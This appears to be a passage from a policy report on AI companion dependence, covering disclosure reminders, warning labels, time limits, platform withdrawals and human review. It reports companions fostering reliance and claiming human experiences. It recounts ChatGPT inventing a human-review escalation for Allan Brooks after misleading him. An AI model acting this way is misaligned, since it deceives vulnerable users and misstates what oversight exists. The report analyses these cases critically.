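More importantly, all three results measure what the model writes, not whether users saw more of their friends or came to depend less on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for later models, but those tests also grade replies.

Encouragement to see other people can also backfire. It may regularly remind a housebound woman with no visitors of what she lacks. If it follows every intimate remark, users will learn to recognise the script, and some may stop confiding or move to a companion that doesn't use it. A companion can also undermine its own advice. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants said she would like to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that this might be good for her and added, "But until then, you always have me."

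Quarrels are harder because the companion hears only the user's side. One woman in the same study turned to her AI more and more because it reliably told her that she was right and her boyfriend was wrong. A companion could sympathise with her without judging him. But a rule that it must always defend the people in a user's life would be dangerous, since some users have good reason to keep away from a partner or parent. The companion can ask what happened and what the user wants to do, and let the user decide who was right.

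### Reminders that the companion is not human

Some American states require regular reminders that a companion is not human. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that these may be useless or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case, and Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, interviews Campos-Castillo about it. The argument runs as follows:

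1. Lawmakers assume that people would become less attached if they remembered that they were talking to software.
2. People who feel close to a chatbot already know this, and it doesn't stop them.
3. They often confide in it because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder could increase dependence.
4. Many users are comforted by their companion but sad that it isn't a person. Reminders may deepen this sadness, especially in people who have nobody else.
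5. In the worst case, a person who hears that the companion isn't part of this reality may want to leave this reality to join it.

There is good evidence that users know they are talking to an AI. Laestadius told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, that she and Campos-Castillo had studied Replika users who formed lasting friendships and romances with it knowing full well that it was an AI. *Digital Companionship* (2025) likewise describes Replika users who remained aware that their companion was artificial, while most felt a bond at least as strong as those they had with people.

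The claim that reminders encourage confiding is less convincing. If users already know that the companion is software, a reminder gives them no new reason to trust it with a secret. It is more plausible that reminders sadden users, particularly lonely ones, though this depends on their wording and timing.

The fear of suicide is based on a handful of cases. One young person who died had written a final message about joining a chatbot. Two teenagers who died had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community about moving to alternate realities. Campos-Castillo acknowledges that outside stress and poor mental health could have led to both the chatbot use and the interest in shifting. Laestadius adds that some Replika users described feeling suicidal after their companion behaved out of character. Their accounts are a reason to avoid breaking the illusion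 suddenly, but erratic behavior from a chatbot is more disturbing than a calm notice.

None of this evidence comes from an experiment with reminders. Laestadius told Kokal that such research is hard to do ethically because it would involve people in emotional crisis, and that the chatbot companies have the data that could answer the question.

The American Psychological Association, however, supports regular reminders for adolescents. According to The Learning Scientists' *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*, the association is concerned that young people are less likely to question a chatbot's accuracy and intentions, and that chatbots may displace their relationships with people. A 13-year-old may well need to be told things that an adult who chose Replika already knows.

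Another argument for disclosure applies to adults. Someone can know that a companion is software and still believe that it has feelings, as Laestadius herself points out. This belief can grow with use. Kirk and colleagues found that after a month, people who had talked to warm versions of the chatbot scored 11 points higher than users of cold versions on whether AI seems conscious, and 5 points higher on whether it really is. A single conversation did not measurably shift the belief that AI really is conscious. Some companions encourage this belief. One told a participant in Chen and Hiniker's study that it truly existed, and another recommended a restaurant where it claimed to have eaten on a business trip.

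The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Laestadius thinks chatbots should never lie about what they are, and objects mainly to periodic reminders sent regardless of what the user is going through. A provider could therefore state clearly at the start that the companion is software, have it answer honestly whenever a user sincerely asks what it is, and stop it from claiming a body or a past except within an agreed story. The provider should also delay a scheduled reminder if the user is in distress and the law allows the delay.

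### Notices about particular replies

A notice can instead point out a specific problem, such as flattery in the reply the user has just received. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 45 Americans who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. Participants installed a browser extension that sent each exchange with ChatGPT or Claude to a second language model. If this model found one of 14 kinds of problem, a label appeared under the reply, and the user could click it for an explanation. In the first week the extension recorded problems without showing them, and in the second it showed the labels.

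Afterwards, 44 of the 45 agreed that the tool had made them more aware of potential harms, but their behaviour changed little. They asked for a source, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged replies in the first week and 10.8% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated 80% of notices about overconfidence as helpful, but only 42% of notices about the chatbot presenting itself as human. The low figure fits Laestadius's view that most people don't need to be told that a chatbot isn't human.

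The study also shows how notices can backfire. The model flagged 44% of replies in the second week, and warnings that frequent are easy to ignore. Some participants felt more comfortable trusting replies without a warning, and participants reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often while the notices were on. A companion user might similarly take a week without warnings as evidence that the relationship is healthy, when the software has missed the problem.

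The study had no control group, and participants could earn up to $40 for rating the notices, so they probably gave them more attention than ordinary users would. Only one of their conversations was mainly about mental health. Elangovan and colleagues were testing whether people think more critically about chatbot replies, and their results provide little evidence about whether a notice could reduce emotional dependence.

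### Break prompts and time limits

After a period of continuous use, a break prompt suggests that the user stop for a while. OpenAI added these prompts to ChatGPT for long sessions but reported no results for them in its October 2025 announcement. Users can easily dismiss the prompts, so they restrict nobody, but they can interrupt at a bad moment. Session length is also a doubtful trigger, since it did not distinguish dependent users in the survey by Milton and colleagues. It would be better to prompt users at hours when they have said they want to be asleep.

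Time limits go further by closing the conversation or locking the app. The case for them comes mostly from other technologies. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) cites studies in which reminders, delays and lockouts reduced distraction and mindless scrolling on social media, and sometimes left people feeling more in control, but often annoyed them. These benefits may not carry over to companion apps, because being locked out of a video feed is different from being cut off while confiding in a companion.

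Chen and Gero gave 24 people short writing tasks to do with a chatbot and made the chatbot harder to use in six ways, for example by hiding each reply after 15 seconds. Every obstacle made the work slower and more demanding, and people changed how they worked to get round it. The researchers considered making users wait a long time for each reply, but rejected this as out of proportion to a short exchange and possibly punitive. They say long delays may suit apps that people are trying to use less.

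None of this evidence comes from randomised trials that measured dependence on a companion. The large trials by Fang and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues did not test break prompts or time limits. A provider that introduces either one is therefore experimenting on its users and needs a comparison group, just as hotlines need one for their care plans for frequent callers.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions increased attachment even though sessions lasted ten minutes at most, which is a reason to doubt that time limits prevent it. A limit might protect someone's sleep or leave them more time for friends without weakening the bond.

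Limits can also do harm. A user who is cut off in distress may have nobody else awake to talk to. Others will open a different chatbot, since nearly half of the companion users in the Elon survey already used more than one. Expecting to lose access may also make users long for it more, as seemed to happen in the last week of Kirk and colleagues' trial. And if users can pay to lift a limit, as the woman with the quarrelsome AI boyfriend could, the provider has a reason to make them want more.

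A better time limit would be one the user sets for their own reasons. It would give enough warning to end the conversation naturally and would never lock out someone who appeared to be in danger. A student who wants to stop at midnight might welcome a companion that starts winding down at 11:45, but the same setting would not help a widower who talks to his companion for an hour every evening.

### One message, three replies

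Suppose a woman argues with her sister, opens the app late at night and writes that her companion is the only one who understands her.

The companion could reply, "I always will. Your family doesn't see you the way I do. Stay a bit longer?" It would be confirming that she has nobody else, taking her side against people it knows only from her account, and asking her not to leave. She would probably like it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who was afraid of ending up alone, began to see her companion as more like a person when it told her "you have me". Developers often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, where, according to Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking behaviour is most appealing. A model trained this way could learn to write such replies even if nobody asked for them.

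The companion could also reply, "I'm an AI and can't understand you. Please talk to a friend or a therapist." This ends the subject just after she has said that she feels misunderstood, though no part of it is unreasonable and a cautious lawyer might prefer it. It also sends her to friends she may not have, at an hour when no therapist is working. She may conclude that she should keep such feelings to herself.

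A third reply might be: "That sounds like a lonely end to the day. I'm an AI and only know what you tell me, but I can help you think it over. What do you wish your sister had understood?" This takes her feeling seriously and acknowledges the companion's limits without dwelling on them. The question brings her back to her sister without assuming that either of them was right. The companion should say goodnight if she does, but if she answers, it could help her work out what to say in the morning.

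OpenAI published its own example reply to a similar remark, from someone who prefers talking to AI over real people. The reply thanks the user, explains that ChatGPT is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. The question is useful because the answer may show what is going wrong elsewhere. The reply also tells the user that they deserve connection with others, which is kind but could sting if they have tried and failed to find it.

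The best reply also depends on things that can't be known from a single message. If the line belongs to a character in a story, a remark about being an AI would be an irritating interruption. If the woman avoids her sister because her sister mistreats her, the companion should ask about someone else. If she adds that she can't see the point of going on, the companion should ask her directly whether she is thinking about suicide and tell her how to reach a crisis line. If she has written nearly the same thing every night for a month, a better-worded reply is unlikely to be enough.

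## Restricting, changing or shutting down a companion

If milder measures fail, a provider can withdraw the companion by closing the service, barring some users, or removing the feature or model they were attached to. This is the strongest step a provider can take without involving a person, and it can badly hurt the people it is meant to protect.

Most of the evidence comes from changes that companies imposed on large groups of users at once. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 such changes, made on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Companies gave users adequate notice in only ten cases and offered practical help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations, in eight.

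### Replika's erotic role-play

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature, for all users without warning. Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, which now responded to their advances with "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last, and Reddit moderators began posting links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, the company let people who had joined before February switch back to the earlier version.

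*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the update. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by one over the same weeks of 2022. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%), while 321 posts mentioned refunds. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classed as sad and found that 40 linked the sadness to losing the companion altogether.

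This is good evidence that many users were upset and that some were grieving. It is weaker evidence of a decline in mental health, because the people who posted in February may not have been the same people who posted in January. The data also end in February, so they can't show whether restoring the feature helped.

### Soulmate

Some months later the companion app Soulmate closed after changes at the company behind it. Users had about a week's notice and no practical help. Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 of them around the time of the shutdown. According to Do and colleagues' summary of her study, users often described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that some held digital funerals. Banks's study describes what the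 loss meant to users, but it wasn't designed to measure how much worse they felt than before or how long that lasted.

### GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model that many ChatGPT users had been talking to, with GPT-5, which it presumably saw as an upgrade. Some users felt that they had lost a friend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one who addressed the companion by name and wished there had been "a chance to say goodbye". Users' protests led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. In early 2026 it announced that access to the model through its API would end that February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

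The return had two drawbacks. Users had to pay for a subscription to keep their companion, and they learned that protest could reverse a withdrawal, which gave them reason to hope that the second one wasn't final either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues analysed about 800 Reddit posts on the end of AI relationships and found that people who thought a loss was reversible often got stuck trying to undo it. One user kept feeding old conversations into new chatbots, watched the companion "glitch, and die again", and called this an addiction.

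*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also cites a researcher who regards users' attachment to GPT-4o as a safety concern in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. That is possible, but people would also campaign to keep a model that was doing them good, so a provider can't tell from the protest whether the attachment was unhealthy.

### Character.AI's users under 18

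In late October 2025, under legal pressure that included the Garcia case, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 on November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day. Of the four cases, only this one gave users something like a taper, with about four weeks' notice and reduced hours before the cutoff.

The cap was crude because it affected only heavy users. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) mentions reports of teenagers who used the app for up to seven hours a day. For them the cap was a steep cut, followed a few weeks later by another. A teenager who chatted for half an hour each evening would not have noticed the cap, and would then have gone from half an hour to nothing in one day.

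Bryant (2025), in *More than a Chatbot*, reports that a youth advisory council predicted the ban would cause grief, confusion and anger, and the California Department of Public Health directed young people to mental health support before the deadline. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban a much-needed intervention, though they report that several users described it as "absolute hell". Namvarpour and colleagues found that knowing the companion was software didn't prevent grief or distress in the posts they studied.

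None of this shows whether the ban did more good than harm. That would require measuring teenagers' mood, sleep and time with friends before and after the ban, and no such study seems to have been published. Users could also easily evade the ban by signing up with a false age, and anecdotally some young people still get in. If the most dependent teenagers were the most determined to get around the ban, it was least effective for the teenagers people worried about most.

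### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

A year later, adults faced losing their companions. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. *An Update on Character.ai* warned of a possible closure, linked to support resources, and reminded users that they could export their data. The company also promised to try to warn subscribers before changing paid features. Users then waited seven weeks to learn whether anyone would keep the app running.

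Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in November, won the December 1 auction for the app. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that a judge made Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. Character.AI put the bid at "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration", while The News International gives the cash part as $24.7 million. Disney will pay a separate $20 million for some legal claims and a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

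The sale was not final as of December 5, 2026. The bankruptcy court had planned to consider it on December 3 and 4, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), but the hearing is now scheduled for December 7 and 8. If the court approves the sale, the company expects to complete it around December 31. If the first deal fails, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, could buy the app.

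Adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories under the new owner, but the company's announcement excludes the accounts and data of users under 18 from the transfer. Attorneys general from 42 states had moved to block a sale over children's privacy, and they count 2.1 million minors' accounts among more than 21 million in the United States. The exclusion protects these children by keeping their intimate conversations from a buyer, but they would also lose any characters and old chats they still had unless the company makes other arrangements.

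### Different reasons, the same loss

Providers withdraw companions to protect users, to satisfy the law or for financial reasons. The maker of Yara AI, a mental health chatbot, closed it over safety concerns. Replika acted under threat of a fine. The maker of Moxie, a robot companion for children aged five to ten, shut down when a funding round collapsed. These reasons often overlap, as they did when Character.AI barred minors. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a different reason, which was to replace it with a newer product.

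A provider's reason for restricting, changing or shutting down a companion matters when judging the provider. A company that claims to be protecting users should have evidence that they will be better off, whereas a bankrupt one may have no choice. But whatever the reason, the user loses the chance to continue with a particular companion that remembers them and behaves in a familiar way.

Do and colleagues therefore look at what a change interrupts. They used software to analyse 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments about 19 of their 30 events, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after, and used three unrelated forums to allow for general trends. After an average change, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal feelings by 11.5%. When the change removed or restricted something the relationship depended on, the odds of a post expressing suicidal feelings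 rose by a further 46%, and loneliness by 35%, compared with changes that didn't.

These are relative figures. If the software had previously flagged 2% of posts as suicidal, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%. The estimate for suicidal expression is also so uncertain that there may have been no effect. The software judged posts by their words and short phrases, so it could have mistaken some mentions of a companion's "death" for mentions of the writer's own. The finding that changes to the relationship cause more distress than other changes is more believable than any single percentage, because it held for several kinds of distress. Do and colleagues did not test whether users took a withdrawal better when its purpose was to protect them.

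### When withdrawal does more harm than the attachment

No study has compared the two harms in the same people. Do and colleagues' data stop after two weeks, so they capture the distress but not whether anyone later went back to their friends. The evidence may therefore make withdrawal look worse than it is.

The effect of changing a companion is hard to judge. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year, during a lonely and stressful period. After an update made the companion distant, the user felt rejected, grieved and left for good. Whether this was a success depends on what took the companion's place, but a provider that looked only at hours of use would count it as one.

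Providers still have good reasons not to use withdrawal against attachment alone. Most interventions mainly burden users the provider has misjudged, but withdrawal also burdens those it has judged correctly, because the most dependent users have the most to lose. Withdrawal across a whole platform affects everyone else as well. If one user in 20 is overreliant, it does good overall only if the average benefit to those users is more than 19 times the average harm to the others.

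Taking away the companion would almost certainly do the housebound woman more harm than the attachment does, because it is most of her company. The student who can't log off at night might sleep better without her companion, but a limit she chose herself could achieve that without taking away the comfort. Withdrawing a companion is easier to defend when the companion is itself dangerous, for example because it encourages self-harm and the provider can't reliably stop it. Even then, the provider may be able to remove only one character or feature.

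### Notice, tapering, exports and goodbyes

If a provider has to withdraw a companion, it can try to soften the loss, but few of the possible measures have good evidence behind them.

| Measure | Who has used it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Soulmate; Character.AI for under-18s | One experiment in its favour; mixed results from real changes |
| Option to go back | Replika; OpenAI with GPT-4o | One experiment, with an imagined update |
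| Practical help of any kind | Companies in 8 of 30 cases | Less loneliness and depression at first, but no randomised test |
| Export of conversations | Inflection, for its chatbot Pi; Character.AI | No separate test |
| Tapering | Character.AI for under-18s | No published comparison with a sudden end |
| Final conversation | No major platform, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Only proposed |

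In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, an immersive interaction with an AI ended either suddenly or after a warning. People who were warned felt less loss, especially if they were strongly attached. This result may not fully apply to people who have had a companion for several years. A study by Do and colleagues found no clear difference in immediate distress between announced and unannounced changes, but signs of depression grew faster afterwards when users hadn't had adequate notice. Their measure of notice was rough, since it counted Soulmate's one week as adequate. Giving notice places little burden on a provider, and there seems to be no good argument for withholding it unless the companion is putting someone in danger.

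De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update that either made their companion cold or left it unchanged. Among those who imagined a cold companion, expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100, or 39 if the company let them return to the old version. That was still well above the scores of people who imagined no change, which were between 8 and 16. Keeping an old model available for a while should therefore help, as long as the provider says from the start when access will end. Without an end date, people could face the same uncertainty as GPT-4o's users.

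Even an improvement to a companion can feel like a loss to its users. In another of these experiments, people imagined a more capable companion that was also in love with 600 other users. They agreed that it was technically better but still mourned the old one.

In real withdrawals, practical help has had the most encouraging results. When companies offered none, the odds of loneliness in users' posts rose by a further 49%. Practical help included refunds, mental health resources, exports and access to an older model, so it's unclear from this figure which of these helped. Companies that offer help may also handle the rest of the change better, which could explain part of the difference.

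Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend letting users export their conversations so that they can keep a record of something that mattered to them. Users can also use the export to rebuild the companion elsewhere. This benefits a contented user, but it could prolong an overreliant user's dependence, as it did for the person who kept reviving the same companion. That risk doesn't justify refusing an export, because the conversations belong to the user, but an export alone is a poor way to end an unhealthy attachment.

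Tapering is intuitive, and researchers who study frequent callers to helplines have proposed it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest running the old and new models side by side for a time, or a "sunset mode" in which the companion acknowledges the coming change. A taper gives people time to find other company, but it could also prolong distress, since the approaching end seemed to sadden people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A sensible taper would start from each person's own level of use rather than from a cap that most people never reach.

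The final conversation is the least tested idea. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed a companion in the form of a cloud so that users expect from the start that it will disperse. When a user makes progress, for instance by contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites them to consider ending the relationship and reviews what they have learned. But a user who wants to keep the companion could learn to stop mentioning friends. The designers acknowledge that some users have no human relationships to move on to.

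A simpler goodbye would avoid both problems. The companion could tell the user when it will close, thank them, and offer to revisit conversations they valued. It shouldn't plead or act out its own death, since the user can't prevent the closure and may feel guilty about it.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found that people who had decided to leave seemed to reach closure more easily than those whose companions had changed or disappeared. Some of that difference must arise because people who choose to leave are already ready to go. The finding still favours giving users a say in the timing wherever the provider can. A company that is retiring a model anyway could also test what helps by randomly assigning users four or twelve weeks' notice, with or without a final conversation, and asking all of them how they are six months later.

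## When a person should review or join a conversation

A provider can reword replies, set time limits or close its service without anyone on its staff reading a conversation. When it does involve people, they can do four jobs, each with its own benefits and drawbacks.

| Job | What a person adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing: reading a sample of conversations to see how well the software works | Someone who can answer for the system's errors | Privacy, including that of users who showed no sign of trouble |
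| Human review: reading a flagged conversation and deciding what to do | Context, and the discretion to make an exception | Privacy, delay, and decisions that vary with the reviewer |
| Contact: writing to the user, or to someone they have named | A chance to find out how the user really is | A disclosure that nobody can take back |
| Human takeover: replacing the AI in the chat | A listener who is responsible for what they say | Delay, many trained staff, and the loss of the listener the user chose |

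Mario Treto Jr., head of the Illinois department that regulates professions, told Fortune (2025) that therapy takes empathy, clinical judgement and ethical responsibility, none of which AI can truly replicate yet. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* adds that a licensed therapist who harms a patient faces professional and legal consequences, while an app that misses a teenager's suicidal crisis faces none. Both arguments are about licensed professionals. A contractor who rates chatbot replies has no licence to lose, so hiring people to read chats doesn't by itself make a provider more accountable.

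### Auditing a sample

Some providers already have people read ordinary conversations. OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT chats and rate the replies, according to a 404 Media investigation described in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where the person lives. OpenAI first removes personal details with software, which it admits can miss some. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI had told users that people might read their chats, the company didn't answer, and it pointed to a help page only after the story came out.

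Other companies tell users more clearly about human review. Anthropic told 404 Media that people review chats only from users who have opted in, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users in a notice that people review some saved chats. A companion provider should be at least as open, because its users' chats are likely to be more intimate than most.

A provider needs only a few reviewers to measure how often its dependence detector flags users wrongly. For the detector in the earlier example, which had a precision of 12%, an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen flags would measure that precision to within about two percentage points. At ten minutes a conversation, the audit would take four people a week. Missed cases are much harder to count. In that example, only about 150 of the million users were dependent and unflagged, so auditors who read the chats of 10,000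 unflagged users would expect to find one or two of them. They would do better to concentrate on users whom the software had scored just below its threshold.

### How OpenAI reviews flagged conversations

OpenAI has described its review process in most detail for violence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software first looks for signs of trouble in what users write and do. Trained staff then read each flagged conversation, along with the messages around it and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation. In that investigation, colleagues assess the risk against structured criteria, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

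OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI believes the referrals are disrupting violent plots, but it didn't disclose how many led to an arrest or turned out to be mistaken. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including particular figures.

As evidence, OpenAI pointed to two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry, and the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may well have protected a child. But if the lawyer is right, investigators saw only half of the conversation,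 when human review is supposed to be justified by people's ability to consider the context. Reviewers also need both sides when judging attachment, because a user's declaration of love reads differently if the companion asked for it.

Human review also makes appeals possible. In its April 2026 statement, OpenAI commits to reviewing appeals against its enforcement decisions. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated six days later, is weaker, saying only that the company "may reassess" a decision. Appeals are becoming more important as software takes over some of these decisions. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) describes a new feature that can automatically end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. If the feature mistakes a crime novelist's work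 for such a fixation, a person will need to correct the error.

### When OpenAI tells someone else

OpenAI's rules on contacting others depend on the user's age and on who is in danger. The company doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) gives privacy as the reason, and its April 2026 statement still mentions police only for danger to others. The 988 Lifeline, by contrast, requires its counsellors to send emergency services if nothing else will keep a suicidal caller safe. Part of the difference is defensible, because a counsellor has talked to the caller and sought their cooperation, while OpenAI's reviewers have only read a chat.

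OpenAI may notify parents who have linked accounts with their teenager if its software and reviewers detect that the teenager is in acute distress. The parents can't read the conversation. In July 2026 the company extended these notices to cover teenagers who break its rules on violence, according to *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026).

Adults can choose someone themselves. A feature launched in May 2026 lets a user nominate one adult, who has a week to accept. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the current help page, sets out what follows:

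1. Software detects that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact. If the user doesn't get this warning, nobody reviews the conversation and the contact hears nothing.
3. Trained reviewers read the conversation and decide whether the concern is serious.
4. If it is, the contact receives a short message that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way, with encouragement to check in. It contains no details of the chat.

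A user who wants to confide in ChatGPT without anyone stepping in can choose not to enrol in Trusted Contact. Those who do enrol get a warning in time to speak to their contact themselves, and the chatbot suggests ways to start that conversation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI aims to complete each review in less than an hour. That is quick for a company of its size but slow for someone in immediate danger, and OpenAI stresses that the feature is not an emergency service.

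The biggest weakness of ChatGPT's trusted contacts feature may be that few people know about it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account, and ChatGPT never mentioned the feature. When she asked about it, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. She was using voice mode, and OpenAI confirmed that the feature isn't available there. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

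Suicide prevention experts gave NPR mixed opinions of the feature. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University would ideally offer it to everyone before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, had held focus groups in which survivors of suicidal crises asked for something like it. But Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, and she doubted that a chatbot could get them past that belief. The feature therefore probably works best for people who are already fairly open with someone, and a housebound woman with no visitors may have nobody to nominate.

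None of these arrangements covers emotional overreliance. Someone who talks to ChatGPT all night and has stopped seeing friends won't trigger a message to a trusted contact unless suicide comes up. That fits the high threshold for telling a third party when no life is at stake.

### Taking over the chat

OpenAI's published procedures don't include human takeover, though Chinese regulators have taken up the idea. OpenAI came closest in August 2025, when it said it was exploring a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis became acute.

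When a staff member takes over a conversation, the user has someone who can ask how they are and act on the answer. But people who confide in a companion because it isn't a person may feel exposed when a stranger who has read their conversation joins it. If the staff member pretended to be the companion instead, this would deceive users when they are most vulnerable, and they could never again be sure who was writing.

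It would usually be better for the companion to ask whether the user wants to talk to a person and, if so, connect them to an existing crisis line. The crisis line has trained counsellors on duty at night, which few companion companies could afford. If the user refuses, the companion can keep talking to them, giving a reviewer time to read the conversation.

### Allan Brooks and the report that went nowhere

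A provider's chatbot has to describe truthfully any human help the provider offers. In May 2025, ChatGPT spent nearly a month persuading a man named Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, read more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes what happened after Brooks realised that none of it was true.

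Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about this immediately. The chatbot replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When he asked if that was true, it insisted that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had manually raised another. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it told him the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

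ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot couldn't start a human review and couldn't see whether other software had flagged the conversation. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, warning that others might be less lucky. Support replied with advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him. When he complained, he received a general message about chatbots making mistakes, and a third attempt went no better. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so software could have picked out this conversation for a person to read.

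A false promise of help can be worse than no promise, because someone who thinks help is coming may stop looking for it. Brooks was sceptical enough to keep asking. Adler mentions another distressed user, who believed he was messaging OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT and who died in April 2025.

Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of what it can do, testing regularly whether it describes itself honestly, and including that honesty in the principles for its behaviour. The NPR producer's experience in September 2026 suggests that the problem persists, though this time ChatGPT denied a feature that exists. A companion app also has to be honest about its abilities during a story. A character may promise to send a knight to the rescue, but if the user is really asking for help, the companion has to drop the fiction and explain what it can and can't arrange.

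People at OpenAI eventually answered Brooks by email, so in a sense he got the human attention he had been promised. It was useless because nobody who answered seemed able to understand his report or pass it on. Before a provider tells users that a person will look at their case, it should also make sure that person has the training and authority to act on it.

### A therapist from the company that sells the companion

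In August 2026, EVA AI, a company that sells romantic AI characters, was advertising for a licensed therapist to help people with their AI relationships at $200 a session, according to TechRadar's *'Bi-polar, angry and forgetful’ romantic chatbots are leaving the humans dating them* (2026). The advert didn't require experience with AI. At the end of that month the company hadn't announced a hire, but people could already join a waiting list for sessions, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly, a commentary site by Markus Brinsa.

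There is probably a need for therapists who specialise in relationships with AI partners. In EVA AI's own survey of 1,000 adults with AI partners, 72% wanted such a therapist and 63% had hidden their relationship for fear of being judged. The company hasn't explained how it recruited them, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But someone who is ashamed of having an AI partner might well prefer a therapist who is used to such relationships.

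The therapist would have loyalties to both the client and the company. A therapist has to put the client first, which may mean advising them to use EVA AI less or leave it. But the company sells an in-app currency that unlocks romantic messages, and it promises in EVA AI's app store listing that "You get closer over time." If a user's attachment went wrong, the company would be connected with both the attachment and the treatment. Brinsa points out that the advert does not specify who pays for the sessions, what happens to the clinical records, or whether the therapist can refer a client to someone independent.

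An interview with EVA AI's current relationship expert, the psychotherapist Jaime Bronstein, shows how loyalty to the company could affect an expert's advice. Bronstein told TechRadar that therapy should remain human for now, and described ChatGPT responding dangerously to a desperate user. She added that EVA AI's chatbot was better trained and wouldn't answer like that. She may be right, but she offered no evidence, and a client would find it hard to tell her professional opinion from her employer's marketing.

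A provider could reduce its conflict of interest by copying the counselling schemes that many employers offer. The employer pays an outside firm, staff choose whether to use it, and the employer doesn't see who said what. A companion provider could pay for independent therapists on the same terms, with a written guarantee that they may advise clients to stop using the companion. The therapists could still report recurring problems without naming anyone. Brinsa's test is whether such reports could force changes to the product.

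### How many reviewers it would take

Instead of these limited schemes, a provider could have a person read every conversation that suggests unhealthy attachment. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If 0.15% of them show heightened attachment, as it estimated a year earlier, and the software flags exactly those people, one ten-minute review for each would take 300,000 hours.

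- 0.15% of 1.2 billion is 1.8 million users a week.
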